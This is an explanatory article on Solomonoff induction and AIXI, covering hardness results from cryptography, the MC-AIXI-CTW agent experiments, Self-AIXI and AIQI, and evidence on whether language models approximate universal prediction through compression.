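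In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved that one-way functions are the only obstacle to a task called universal extrapolation. Given only the output of any fast program that makes random choices, the task is to generate choices that could have led to that output, with nearly the right probabilities. To predict a sequence, one generates choices that fit the part seen so far and runs the program onward. If the program picks a random short program and runs it for a limited time, the result is a time-bounded version of Solomonoff induction.

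*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states the theorem formally: universal extrapolation is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. This version has several conditions:

- The source must run in polynomial time.
- The guarantee is for data that the source produces at random, so the method may fail on rare outputs.
- The probabilities are approximate, with an error below 1/p(n) for any chosen polynomial p, where n is the length of the source's input.
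- The method has to work only for infinitely many values of n, and it may use a different program for each.

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when this length is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm fails on at least a small but not negligible share of strings.

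Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, constructed strong learning algorithms assuming that one-way functions do not exist. They later proved a stronger result from a stronger assumption, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. The stronger assumption is that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the complexity of every string. For a string of n bits, the estimate must lie between the string's ordinary Kolmogorov complexity and its time-bounded complexity plus a multiple of log n.

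It follows that a single efficient predictor works for every source of at most s bits that runs for at most t steps. The predictor is given s and t but not the source. Its probabilities are within ε of the true ones, except with probability δ over the data and the position in the sequence. Its running time is polynomial in s, t, the length of the data, 1/ε and 1/δ, so there is no factor of 2^s. The predictor matches only a short recent stretch of the history, because matching all of it at once could take exponential time. It treats the rest as background information that programs may consult.

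However, it needs a lot of data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proof requires around 10^13 bits for a 100-bit source with ε and δ both at 0.1, while Solomonoff induction needs about 10^5 bits. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

Anyone who found an efficient, general version of Solomonoff induction could use it to break every cipher that relies on one-way functions. If cryptography is secure, no such predictor exists. Secure cryptography would even rule out a general learner that does only slightly better than guessing on typical tasks.

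### Chess on larger boards

Chess is also extremely hard in theory. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on boards of any size, without the 50-move rule, is EXPTIME-complete. Deciding who wins from a given position is therefore as hard as any problem that computers can solve in exponential time, and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Yet a home computer needs only seconds per move to play very well on a standard board.

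The theorem describes how the computation needed grows with the size of the board, so it implies nothing about a board of 64 squares, for which a finite table of moves would be enough. The proof relies on contrived positions in which the moves simulate the steps of a computation. The theorem also concerns perfect play, while a chess program only has to play better than its opponents.

The cryptographic obstacle is more serious because it concerns typical cases. For almost every key, no efficient method can predict a secure generator's output even slightly better than chance. But people design ciphers to hide their patterns, and nobody designed the weather or the English language to do that. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the success of machine learning doesn't conflict with the theory, because the hardness results apply to learners that must handle every efficiently computable rule.

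Narrower classes of rules can be easy to learn. One class contains rules that add up weighted yes-or-no features and compare the total with a threshold. If such a rule fits the examples, a standard method called linear programming finds one in polynomial time. A designer who uses this method needs some reason to think the data follow such a rule.

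## What happened when researchers built agents directly from AIXI?

AIXI averages over every program that might describe its environment, then searches through every possible future. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) wanted to find out whether the theory could help anyone design a working agent. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, they replaced AIXI's averaging and search with algorithms that run on an ordinary workstation. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, was the first practical agent to approximate AIXI directly, since Hutter's AIXItl is computable but far too slow to run. Hutter was a coauthor, as was David Silver, who later led the AlphaZero papers.

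### An exact average over small trees

MC-AIXI-CTW considers only one kind of hypothesis, the prediction suffix tree, which predicts the next bit from the few bits before it. The latest bit determines the first branch to take, the bit before that determines the second, and so on until a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. If the leaf has previously been reached *a* times before a 0 and *b* times before a 1, that probability is (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

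Nobody knows in advance how far back each branch should go. Context tree weighting, a method that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, avoids having to choose by averaging over all trees up to a maximum depth. As in Solomonoff induction, each extra bit needed to describe a tree's shape halves the tree's weight.

There are 458,330 trees with a depth of at most 5. At a depth of 32, the smallest in the experiments, the number of trees has about 760 million digits. Yet the method computes the exact average with only 33 small updates for each new bit. It relies on the rule from school algebra that (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd. The right side has four products, but the left side gives the same total with one multiplication. The probability that a tree gives to the data is a product over its leaves, and different trees share many branches, so the method can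 work out each branch once. At every point where a tree could stop or divide, it calculates

P = ½ × (probability of the data if the tree stops here) + ½ × P₀ × P₁

where P₀ and P₁ are the results for the two branches that look one bit further back.

Suppose the maximum depth is 1 and the data are 0101010, with the first bit serving only as context. A tree that doesn't use context counts three 0s and three 1s, and gives these six bits a probability of 5/1,024. A tree that uses the previous bit counts only 1s after a 0 and only 0s after a 1, and gives them a probability of 25/256, 20 times as high. The two trees started with equal weights, so the odds are now 20 to 1 in favour of the second. The second tree gives an 87.5% probability that the next bit is 1, the first gives 50%, and the weighted average is about 86%.

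These trees cannot represent many patterns that are simple for a program. For example, a short program can use a counter to ring a bell on every thousandth step, but a tree that looks only at the last 96 bits cannot count that far.

To use the method in an agent, Veness and colleagues included the agent's actions in the stream of bits as context but did not use the trees to predict them. They also gave each bit of the observation and reward its own set of trees, to keep bits with different meanings separate.

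### Sampling the future

Tic-tac-toe has nine actions and 19,683 ways to fill the board with noughts, crosses and blanks. An exhaustive search nine moves ahead would have to cover about 10^47 sequences of actions and observations. MC-AIXI-CTW uses Monte Carlo tree search instead, as AlphaZero later did in chess.

AlphaZero knows the rules of its game and has a neural network to judge positions, while MC-AIXI-CTW has to learn the rules from experience. Its context trees therefore generate each imagined observation and reward, one bit at a time, and update their counts as if these had happened. When a simulation reaches a history that the search has not visited, it continues with random actions up to a fixed horizon and adds up the reward. The search then restores the old counts and starts another simulation. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward.

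### Eight small games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems, most of which hide some information from it. In Tiger, gold lies behind one door and a tiger behind the other. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens, which indicates the right door 85% of the time. It gains 10 points for finding the gold and loses 100 for finding the tiger. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts out sitting, can hear the tiger only while seated, and has to stand up before opening a door. In the 4×4 grid, the agent has to find one corner without seeing anything. Kuhn poker uses a three-card deck, and the opponent plays a game-theoretically optimal strategy.

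The agent first learned while exploring, and the researchers then measured its average reward over 5,000 steps without exploration. The table lists the resources it needed for optimal or nearly optimal play. The last column is for a simpler planner, which used the same learned trees and number of simulations but chose actions at random after the first step instead of building a search tree.

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulations per step | Seconds per step | Average reward | Simpler planner |
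|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
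| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The agent learned to exploit a predictable opponent at rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. All three moves have an expected reward of zero in an ordinary round, so playing scissors sacrifices nothing on average, and each loss to rock guarantees a win in the next round. This strategy earns an average of 0.25 per round, which is what the agent scored.

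The agent learned slowly by human standards. It needed at least 100,000 games of tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, partly because it first had to learn not to play on occupied squares. In six of the eight games, the simpler planner did as well or almost as well; Extended Tiger was the clear exception. Veness and colleagues thought the simpler planner kept up because their games depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

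In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two older methods. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum published in 1996, grows a single tree and divides a branch when a statistical test finds that the rewards differ. Active-LZ predicts with a scheme from file compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both in every game where they could run the comparison. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and still fell short of the best play at rock-paper-scissors after 100 million steps. The comparison with U-Tree is less certain, because no public version existed and the researchers had to write and tune their own. U-Tree's statistical tests were also slow, which limited it to 50,000 steps in two days of training.

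### Pac-Man with limited sight

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent did not know the layout of the 17×17 maze. At each step it received 16 bits: four for nearby walls, four for ghosts in view, four for food in view, three for the smell of food and one for whether a power pill was active. It gained 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. It lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught by a ghost.

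Nobody knows the best possible score in this game, so Veness and colleagues could show only that the average reward rose with more experience and more search. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

Each step took 26 bits to record, and the agent's trees used only the last 96 bits, which is less than four steps. The agent planned four steps ahead.

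### What the theory supplied

The theory supplied the overall design, which was to average over many models of the environment, give simple ones more weight, and choose the action with the highest expected reward under that average. It also guaranteed that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if a small set of trees describes the environment well. If the environment's rules also stay the same and the agent can recover from any mistake, its average reward should approach the best possible one, though Veness and colleagues admit that their argument for this "isn't completely rigorous".

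Both of the main algorithms came from elsewhere. Context tree weighting came from data compression, and the search was a generalisation of UCT, a planning algorithm from 2006 that Go programs already used. The researchers chose the class of trees, decided how to encode each game in bits, and set the depth of the trees and the planning horizon separately for each game. The encoding may have mattered a great deal. The 2010 paper lists a million steps of experience for rock-paper-scissors, where the later version with separate trees for each bit needed 10,000. (The later paper describes the gain in performance as slight, so other settings may explain part of this difference.)

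Part of AIXI's appeal is that its formula determines when to explore, because its plans take account of what it would learn over its whole lifetime. The approximation planned only 4 or 12 steps ahead, so it lost most of this benefit. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions, as other reinforcement learning methods do. It did so between 90% and 99.99% of the time at first, and less often as training went on.

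### A descendant in Atari games

A refinement of context tree weighting, the prediction method in MC-AIXI-CTW, later helped a different kind of agent explore. Veness, Ng, Hutter and Michael Bowling published the refinement, called context tree switching, in 2012. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind used a simplified form of it to estimate how familiar each screen of an Atari game was.

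Counting exact repeats would not work, because almost every screen differs from the last in some detail. They calculated a "pseudo-count" from the predictor instead. If it gives a screen probability p before learning from it and p′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

N = p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p)

For ordinary counting, this formula returns the true count. If the probability rises from 1% to 2%, N is 0.98, as if the agent had seen the screen about once before. The agent received a bonus reward for screens with low counts and explored much more of Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards.

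The agent was only loosely related to AIXI. A neural network chose the actions, and the agent neither averaged over environments nor planned ahead. It used the trees only to measure novelty for exploration bonuses, which AIXI was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Self-AIXI

Later theorists tried to remove the computationally demanding planning from the ideal itself. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defined Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions as well as its environment. It estimates the reward that would follow each available action if it then behaved as its model of itself predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Self-AIXI therefore looks for the best choice only at the present step, whereas AIXI has to do so at every future step as well. Each improved choice becomes part of the history from which the agent learns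 to predict itself, so later estimates assume better behaviour.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and reaches the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. However, Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, follow the theorist Cole Wyeth in objecting that the proof makes unjustified assumptions. An agent that never tries an action may never find out that its estimate for that action is wrong. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also notes that Self-AIXI still has to explore enough to learn about the world. Kim and Lee repair the result by making the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. Its expected reward then eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible, and that margin depends on how often the agent acts at random.

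The repaired theorem requires the agent's hypotheses about itself to include its actual behaviour. This is difficult because an agent that averages over all computable policies is not itself computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a suitable class of policies using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. The resulting agent has consistent beliefs about itself, but it is only limit-computable, so it remains an ideal rather than a practical design.

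### An agent without a model of the world

AIXI and Self-AIXI both predict what the environment will do. Kim and Lee point out that most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns which actions lead to high reward without predicting what it will observe. They designed AIQI, the first model-free agent proven to behave near-optimally in general environments.

AIQI predicts the total reward over the next H steps for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it occasionally acts at random. It learns the actual total only after those H steps, so it cannot add the total to its history immediately. AIQI therefore adds totals to its history only every N steps, and uses N predictors with staggered schedules so that one is ready at each step.

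Kim and Lee proved that for any margin ε, however small, some settings bring AIQI's expected reward within ε of the best possible and keep it there, with probability 1. As with Self-AIXI, the agent's hypotheses must include the truth about its own behaviour. Tor Lattimore and Hutter had shown in 2011 that AIXI cannot meet this standard when ε is below 1/4, on a scale where the highest possible reward is 1.

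The theorem's settings are demanding. If ε is 0.1 and the agent values each step's reward 1% less than the one before, the theorem requires a horizon of 917 steps, at least 10,000 distinct reward levels, about 1,300 predictors, and a random action at most once in 10,000 steps.

AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to learn from watching bad play. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button ten times in a row. Starting with any other button earns 0.2, and starting with left but then failing earns nothing. AIQI watches a careless player who completes the sequence only 10% of the time. It learns that starting with left is worth 0.1 on average and chooses another button. An agent with a model of the game could work out that pressing left every time earns 1.

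Kim and Lee compared a version of AIQI that predicts with context tree weighting against MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs each. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time in all three, because it didn't need to simulate futures before each move. But the test put MC-AIXI-CTW at a disadvantage by giving it only 40 to 200 simulations per move, compared with 500 during training in the original experiments. It also stopped after 10,000 steps, although the original agent had needed 5 million to play Kuhn poker well. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. Their settings for AIQI also fell outside the theorem, with 2 to 12 predictors and no gap between the horizon and the interval at which it records totals.

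### Neglect or a poor starting point?

The 2026 experiments used three of the same small games as the original experiments. By then, reinforcement learning with neural networks had produced AlphaZero and become a standard stage in training language models. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements, including translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. No agent built directly from AIXI has worked at close to this scale.

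One explanation is that few people tried. The paper on MC-AIXI-CTW has 119 citations in Scopus, few for a field as large as reinforcement learning, and the original experiments ran on a single machine with eight processor cores. Veness and colleagues also left promising ideas unfinished. In a preliminary experiment on the cheese maze, they trained context trees to predict the actions that the search chose, then used these predictions instead of random moves inside the search, which significantly improved the agent's performance. AlphaZero later used a similar loop, in which a neural network learned from the search and then guided it.

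The other explanation is that averaging over trees was a poor starting point. The exact average can be computed quickly only because the trees share branches. Veness and colleagues considered three larger classes of models from the literature on context tree weighting, but prediction time for these grows exponentially with the depth of the context. Even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white picture has more bits than the agent's longest context. The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, and warned that it would need prohibitive amounts of experience when accurate prediction required a large tree.

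The evidence favours this second explanation for context trees, since more money and hardware would not have removed these limits. The implications for AIXI are less clear. A designer could keep AIXI's outline and replace the trees with a neural network that predicts the results of actions. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game and searches with it, roughly fits that description. But MuZero doesn't average over hypotheses or use a universal prior, so its success is weak evidence about the parts of AIXI that distinguish it from other designs that learn a model and plan with it.

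## Does the ideal explain or guide today's leading AI systems?

Agents built directly from AIXI have not progressed beyond small games, while language models, which nobody derived from AIXI, now write software and prove theorems. Some theorists argue that language models nonetheless approximate Solomonoff induction because they are trained to predict. If so, the ideal could help explain why these models work, even if it played no part in their invention. It could also have inspired the people who built them but describe the finished systems poorly. Researchers can use theorems and experiments to test how well the ideal describes these systems, but they need historical evidence to establish whether it influenced their design.

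### Prediction as compression

The case for the description starts from a result in information theory: anyone with a good predictor of text can turn it into a good compressor. The usual method, arithmetic coding, represents a text by a section of the number line between 0 and 1. Suppose a text contains only the letters A and B, and the predictor always gives A a probability of 75%. To encode AAB, the method works as follows:

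1. The first A narrows the section to the first 75% of the line, from 0 to 0.75.
2. The second A narrows it to the first 75% of that, from 0 to 0.5625.
3. B takes the last 25% of what is left, from about 0.42 to 0.56.
4. The encoder sends the bits 0111. Read as the start of a binary fraction, they cover the numbers from 0.4375 to 0.5, which all lie inside the final section.

A recipient who has the same predictor and knows the length of the text can retrace these steps and recover it. The width of the final section is the probability that the predictor gave to the whole text, here 9/64, so the log loss was 2.83 bits. The code takes 4 bits, which saves no space because the text is only three letters long. Rounding makes the code longer than the log loss, but by less than 2 bits however long the text is, so the compressed size of a long text is practically equal to its total log loss.

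Training a language model to reduce log loss on the next token, which is a word or part of one, also trains it as a compressor. A compressor can likewise be turned into a predictor. If adding a 0 to a file lengthens the compressed version by 3 bits and adding a 1 lengthens it by 2, the implied odds are 2 to 1 in favour of 1. A perfect compressor would always find the shortest program that produces a file, and the predictor derived from it would be essentially Solomonoff's, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains.

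### Text models that compress pictures and speech

Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress different kinds of data. They used a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, which they fed to the models in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The largest model was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained mainly on text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The first four rows show standard compressors, which could use the whole file at once.

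| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla slightly better figures for images and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%.)

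Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so memorisation may explain part of its result on text. Its other results are more surprising, because a text model compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The small transformer, also trained to minimise log loss, more than doubled the size of the image and speech data, so this kind of training does not by itself produce a general compressor.

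These figures leave out the 140-gigabyte Chinchilla model, which the recipient needs to decompress anything. Including it raises the compressed size of each file to about 14,000% of the original. At the rates in the table, someone would have to compress about a terabyte of text before Chinchilla and its output together took less space than LZMA2's output. A measure of Kolmogorov complexity would have to include the model, because a program has to contain everything it needs to print the data.

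The sender could shorten the total message by transmitting the short program that trains the model instead of the finished model. The recipient could then train an identical copy while decompressing, and the total would be the length of the training program plus the log loss during training. This is closer to Solomonoff's way of counting, but Delétang and colleagues did not use it because both sides would have to repeat the training, which takes a lot of computation.

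Small transformers can beat standard compressors even when the size of the model is counted as part of the compressed data. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 20 million parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or mixtures of these. The models beat standard compressors only on kinds of data they had trained on. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review of their own group's work, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) conclude that the ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data must appear between 20 million parameters and the billions in the larger models. The mix of training data may also matter.

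*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) objects that beating gzip is a weak test. Ordinary compressors detect repetition and uneven frequencies, so they find no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program prints them. In the paper's experiments, context tree weighting, the method used in MC-AIXI-CTW, predicted the next bit much better than a transformer did, but it was no better at finding the exact rule behind the data or at extrapolating beyond the examples. A system can therefore compress well without finding the program that produced the data.

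### Networks trained on random programs

A more direct argument links log loss to Bayesian updating. In Legg's example with three kinds of coin, the probability of another head after four in a row is 33/34. Suppose a network trains on many sequences of tosses, each from a coin picked at random from the three kinds. To minimise its log loss, it must assign the same probability to another head after four in a row. In general, the best possible predictor for a mixture of sources is the Bayesian one, with the proportions in the mixture as its prior. The network's parameters are fixed after training, but its predictions still adapt to each new sequence. Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues confirmed this for simple coin-tossing tasks. Their networks' predictions matched the exact Bayesian ones, and the internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails.

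If the sources are random programs, the mixture is the universal prior. Nobody can calculate this prior, but it is easy to sample from by tossing a coin for each bit of a program and then running the program. A network could in principle learn to imitate Solomonoff's predictor from such samples, without anyone calculating the ideal predictions.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with a programming language of seven instructions. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. These limits made the target computable and therefore, by Putnam's argument, no longer universal. Most random programs print nothing interesting, so the researchers sampled instructions with uneven probabilities, which made interesting programs 137 times as common. They proved that without the limits on time and length, uneven sampling still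 gives a universal prior, though for a different universal machine. The free choice of machine, which Sterkenburg counts against the theory, helped the researchers here.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five types of network in three sizes, using 64 million sequences per training run. The larger networks generally predicted better. The researchers could not measure how close the networks came to the ideal, so they used a loose substitute based on the length of the program that had printed each sequence, after removing obviously useless instructions. All the networks did better than this substitute. But transformers trained this way were only slightly more accurate than untrained guessing on 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

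In a separate experiment, they trained networks on data from random prediction suffix trees, for which context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian answer. The largest transformer matched that answer almost perfectly on sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training. Transformers failed badly on sequences of 1,024 bits, so they had not learned a general procedure like context tree weighting, which works at any length.

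Genewein and colleagues argue in their review that text from the internet is a better source of training data than random programs because it contains the patterns people care about. They describe large-scale training on varied text as approximating universal prediction, with a strong bias towards human interests. There is still little evidence on the effects of mixing in program-generated data. The review cites Shinnick and colleagues, who found that transformers first trained on such data develop separate internal structures for different parts of algorithmic reasoning.

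There is also evidence that large language models don't update as a Bayesian would. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they would make after one more observation. If today's forecast of heads is 60%, simulating another toss and updating on it must still give 60% on average. Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically break this rule. The review's reply is that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only from a perfectly trained network. This is correct, but it means we can't learn from the theory alone how Bayesian a real model is.

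### Small errors on average, large errors in rare cases

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proves that the effect of stopping training just short of perfection depends on whether one looks at the average source or at a particular one.

A trained network can fail badly on a rare source even if its expected log loss over the whole training mixture is only 0.01 bits above the ideal predictor's, because that loss averages over sources in their training proportions. On a source with a probability of about one in a million, for example, the network could forecast 50% for 10,000 steps in a row and lose 10,000 bits. The failure would hardly show up in training, since it would add only about 0.01 bits (10,000 divided by a million) to the expected loss. The ideal predictor would lose at most about 20 bits on the same source.

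Each extra bit of complexity halves a source's prior probability, so the worst-case damage doubles with every bit. Li and Teng proved that this worst case is unavoidable in general and affects infinitely many sources. They suggest that this helps explain why language models score well on broad benchmarks but can do badly on unusual tasks. The theorem shows that such failures are compatible with excellent average performance, but not that real networks fail in this way.

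The theorem also offers some practical guidance. If designers devote 1% of the training data to an important but rare family of tasks, and training again comes within 0.01 bits of the best possible total, the extra loss on that family is at most about 12 bits on average, however rare the tasks were before. This supports adding synthetic data for neglected tasks. Developers already did that, but the theorem helps estimate how well a given share of the data protects performance on those tasks.

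### Where would the universal prior come from?

Zenil and colleagues raise the more basic objection that log loss does not reward short programs. A network trained to minimise log loss learns to match whatever distribution its data come from. In the experiments of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the preference for short programs came from the program generator. With internet text, any such preference would have to come from the choice of data or the network's design.

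Some theorists have tried to derive the preference from log loss. Wan and Mei, whose argument Zenil and colleagues discuss, point out that a language model, a decoder and a compressed text together form a program that prints the text. Lowering the model's log loss shortens the compressed text, and therefore the program, which raises the program's weight in the universal prior. But this raises only a lower bound on the text's total probability, because infinitely many other programs print the same text and their combined weight may be much larger. In a later version, Wan and Mei explicitly assume the missing step.

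Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The models predicted digits printed by programs from a known set of 177,591 programs. The researchers compared the models with a simple rule that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far, much as the leaves of MC-AIXI-CTW's trees do. If a mixture gives this rule a starting weight of 10%, the mixture's total log loss can never exceed the rule's by more than 3.32 bits. The proof is the same one that gives Solomonoff's bound.

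None of the models stayed within that limit. After 24 digits, the best model had lost 4.5 bits more than the simple rule, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Some of this extra loss arose because the models gave probability to continuations that none of the programs would print. Over 256 digits, the extra loss levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three best models but kept growing for some others. The 7 to 13 bits would fit a mixture that gave the rule a weight between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 8,000.

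The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the researchers' choice of a 10% weight, which Solomonoff's theory does not require. The three best models are therefore consistent with a mixture that includes the counting rule. The models whose losses kept growing are harder to reconcile with the theory, because the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor can exceed that of a computable rule by only a fixed amount.

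### The bias of neural networks towards simple functions

A neural network may be biased toward simple functions before it is trained on any data. Sterkenburg describes a 2025 test of this by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who used functions that turn several yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. With seven inputs, such a function is a table of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 possible tables. Filling in a table by tossing coins would make every table equally likely. When Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random and checked which function it computed, simple functions came up far more often. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity, and this hardly depended on how they drew the random parameters.

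As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, they used a formula based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated stretches in data. They noted a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction, since in both cases every hypothesis has some probability and simpler ones have exponentially more. If real-world data are also simple in this sense, the bias would help explain why networks with enough parameters to memorise their training data still do well on new data.

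Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important but denies that it involves the universal prior. The networks' bias resembles the one built into a popular compression method, which misses many patterns that a short program could produce. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, which makes the finding more robust, but those measures are computable too. Every computable predictor favours whatever is simple by some measure of description length, so calling a bias a preference for simplicity explains little unless one specifies the measure.

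Compression can help explain generalisation without a universal prior. A standard theorem limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples, and the limit is tighter the more the model can be compressed. If a network trained on 10 million independent examples compresses to a million bits, then with 95% confidence its error rate on new examples is at most 19 percentage points higher than on the training examples. With a billion examples, the limit is about 2 points. The limit is valid for any compression method fixed in advance. In 2025, Andrew Gordon Wilson used limits of this kind to argue that large networks generalise because they can represent very complicated solutions but have a soft bias towards simple ones, an explanation that older theories already cover.

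*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a closer connection. Developers often penalise large parameters during training. The paper shows that a network that minimises the log loss plus a suitable penalty of this kind compresses its data almost as well as the best possible program, and the relative difference vanishes as tasks become more complex. Training may not find this network, and no procedure could always find it, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

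The evidence supports only the claims that neural networks can learn to imitate Bayesian updating over the sources in their training data and that they are somewhat biased toward simple patterns. Solomonoff induction explains both facts, but so does a theory with a smaller set of hypotheses and a computable prior. An ability to learn any computable pattern would favor Solomonoff induction, but experiments have not found this ability in language models.

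### Influence on the people who built the systems

The theory has had a place at DeepMind from the beginning, and Legg's thesis seems to have encouraged the founders to start the company. Veness and Hutter, who worked on MC-AIXI-CTW, later co-wrote the DeepMind papers on compression and universal data. But those papers appeared after language models were already successful, and they interpret or extend an existing method. AlphaZero's tree search and neural network did not come from the universal prior either.

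At OpenAI, the main evidence is a 2023 talk by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) cites him as using compression to explain why unsupervised learning (learning from data that nobody has labelled with correct answers) works. A good compressor will exploit whatever two sets of data have in common, so learning to compress one should help with the other. Sutskever may have held this view much earlier, but he gave the talk five years after OpenAI released its first GPT model, so it is weak evidence that the view led to GPT's success.

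The ideal's influence is easier to trace in smaller projects. In 2006 Hutter set up a prize for compressing a file of Wikipedia text, on the premise that compressing information well requires intelligence. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) names this prize as its original inspiration. Its system tackles a set of visual puzzles without first training on a large collection of data. The ideal shaped the system's design, and its designers say they set out to approximate the best possible compressor with a neural network.

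An ideal of Bayesian reasoning also guides Scientist AI, a system that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would average over many possible theories, starting with a preference for simpler ones and weighting each by its probability given the evidence. A neural network would learn to approximate this average, and the designers expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. Scientist AI is a research programme, and the companies behind today's leading models did not start from it.

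### Engines and thermodynamics

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues write that the theory behind AIXI has "arguably" not been the main driver of modern AI, although two of them, Hutter and Legg, would have had every reason to claim the credit. They add that a significant gap remains between the theory and current practice, and that engineers may build a superintelligent system before anyone closes it.

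The same report finds the theory more useful as an explanation. Research on Self-AIXI and AIQI suggests that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. If training on varied data leads towards universal prediction, then a large language model with added planning and search would have roughly AIXI's structure. Genewein and colleagues think this gives some support to the idea that current methods can achieve a lot, but call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They note that today's models still have trouble learning continually, handling very long tasks and planning reliably.

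Their comparison of the theory with thermodynamics fits the history well. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for about a century when the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on their efficiency in 1824. In modern terms, no engine can turn more than

1 − (temperature of the surroundings) / (temperature of the hot gas)

of its heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For gas at 2,000 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is 85%. It follows that a hotter engine can be more efficient. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine that came close to Carnot's ideal. He had to give up the exact cycle, but kept the high compression that the theory had led him to.

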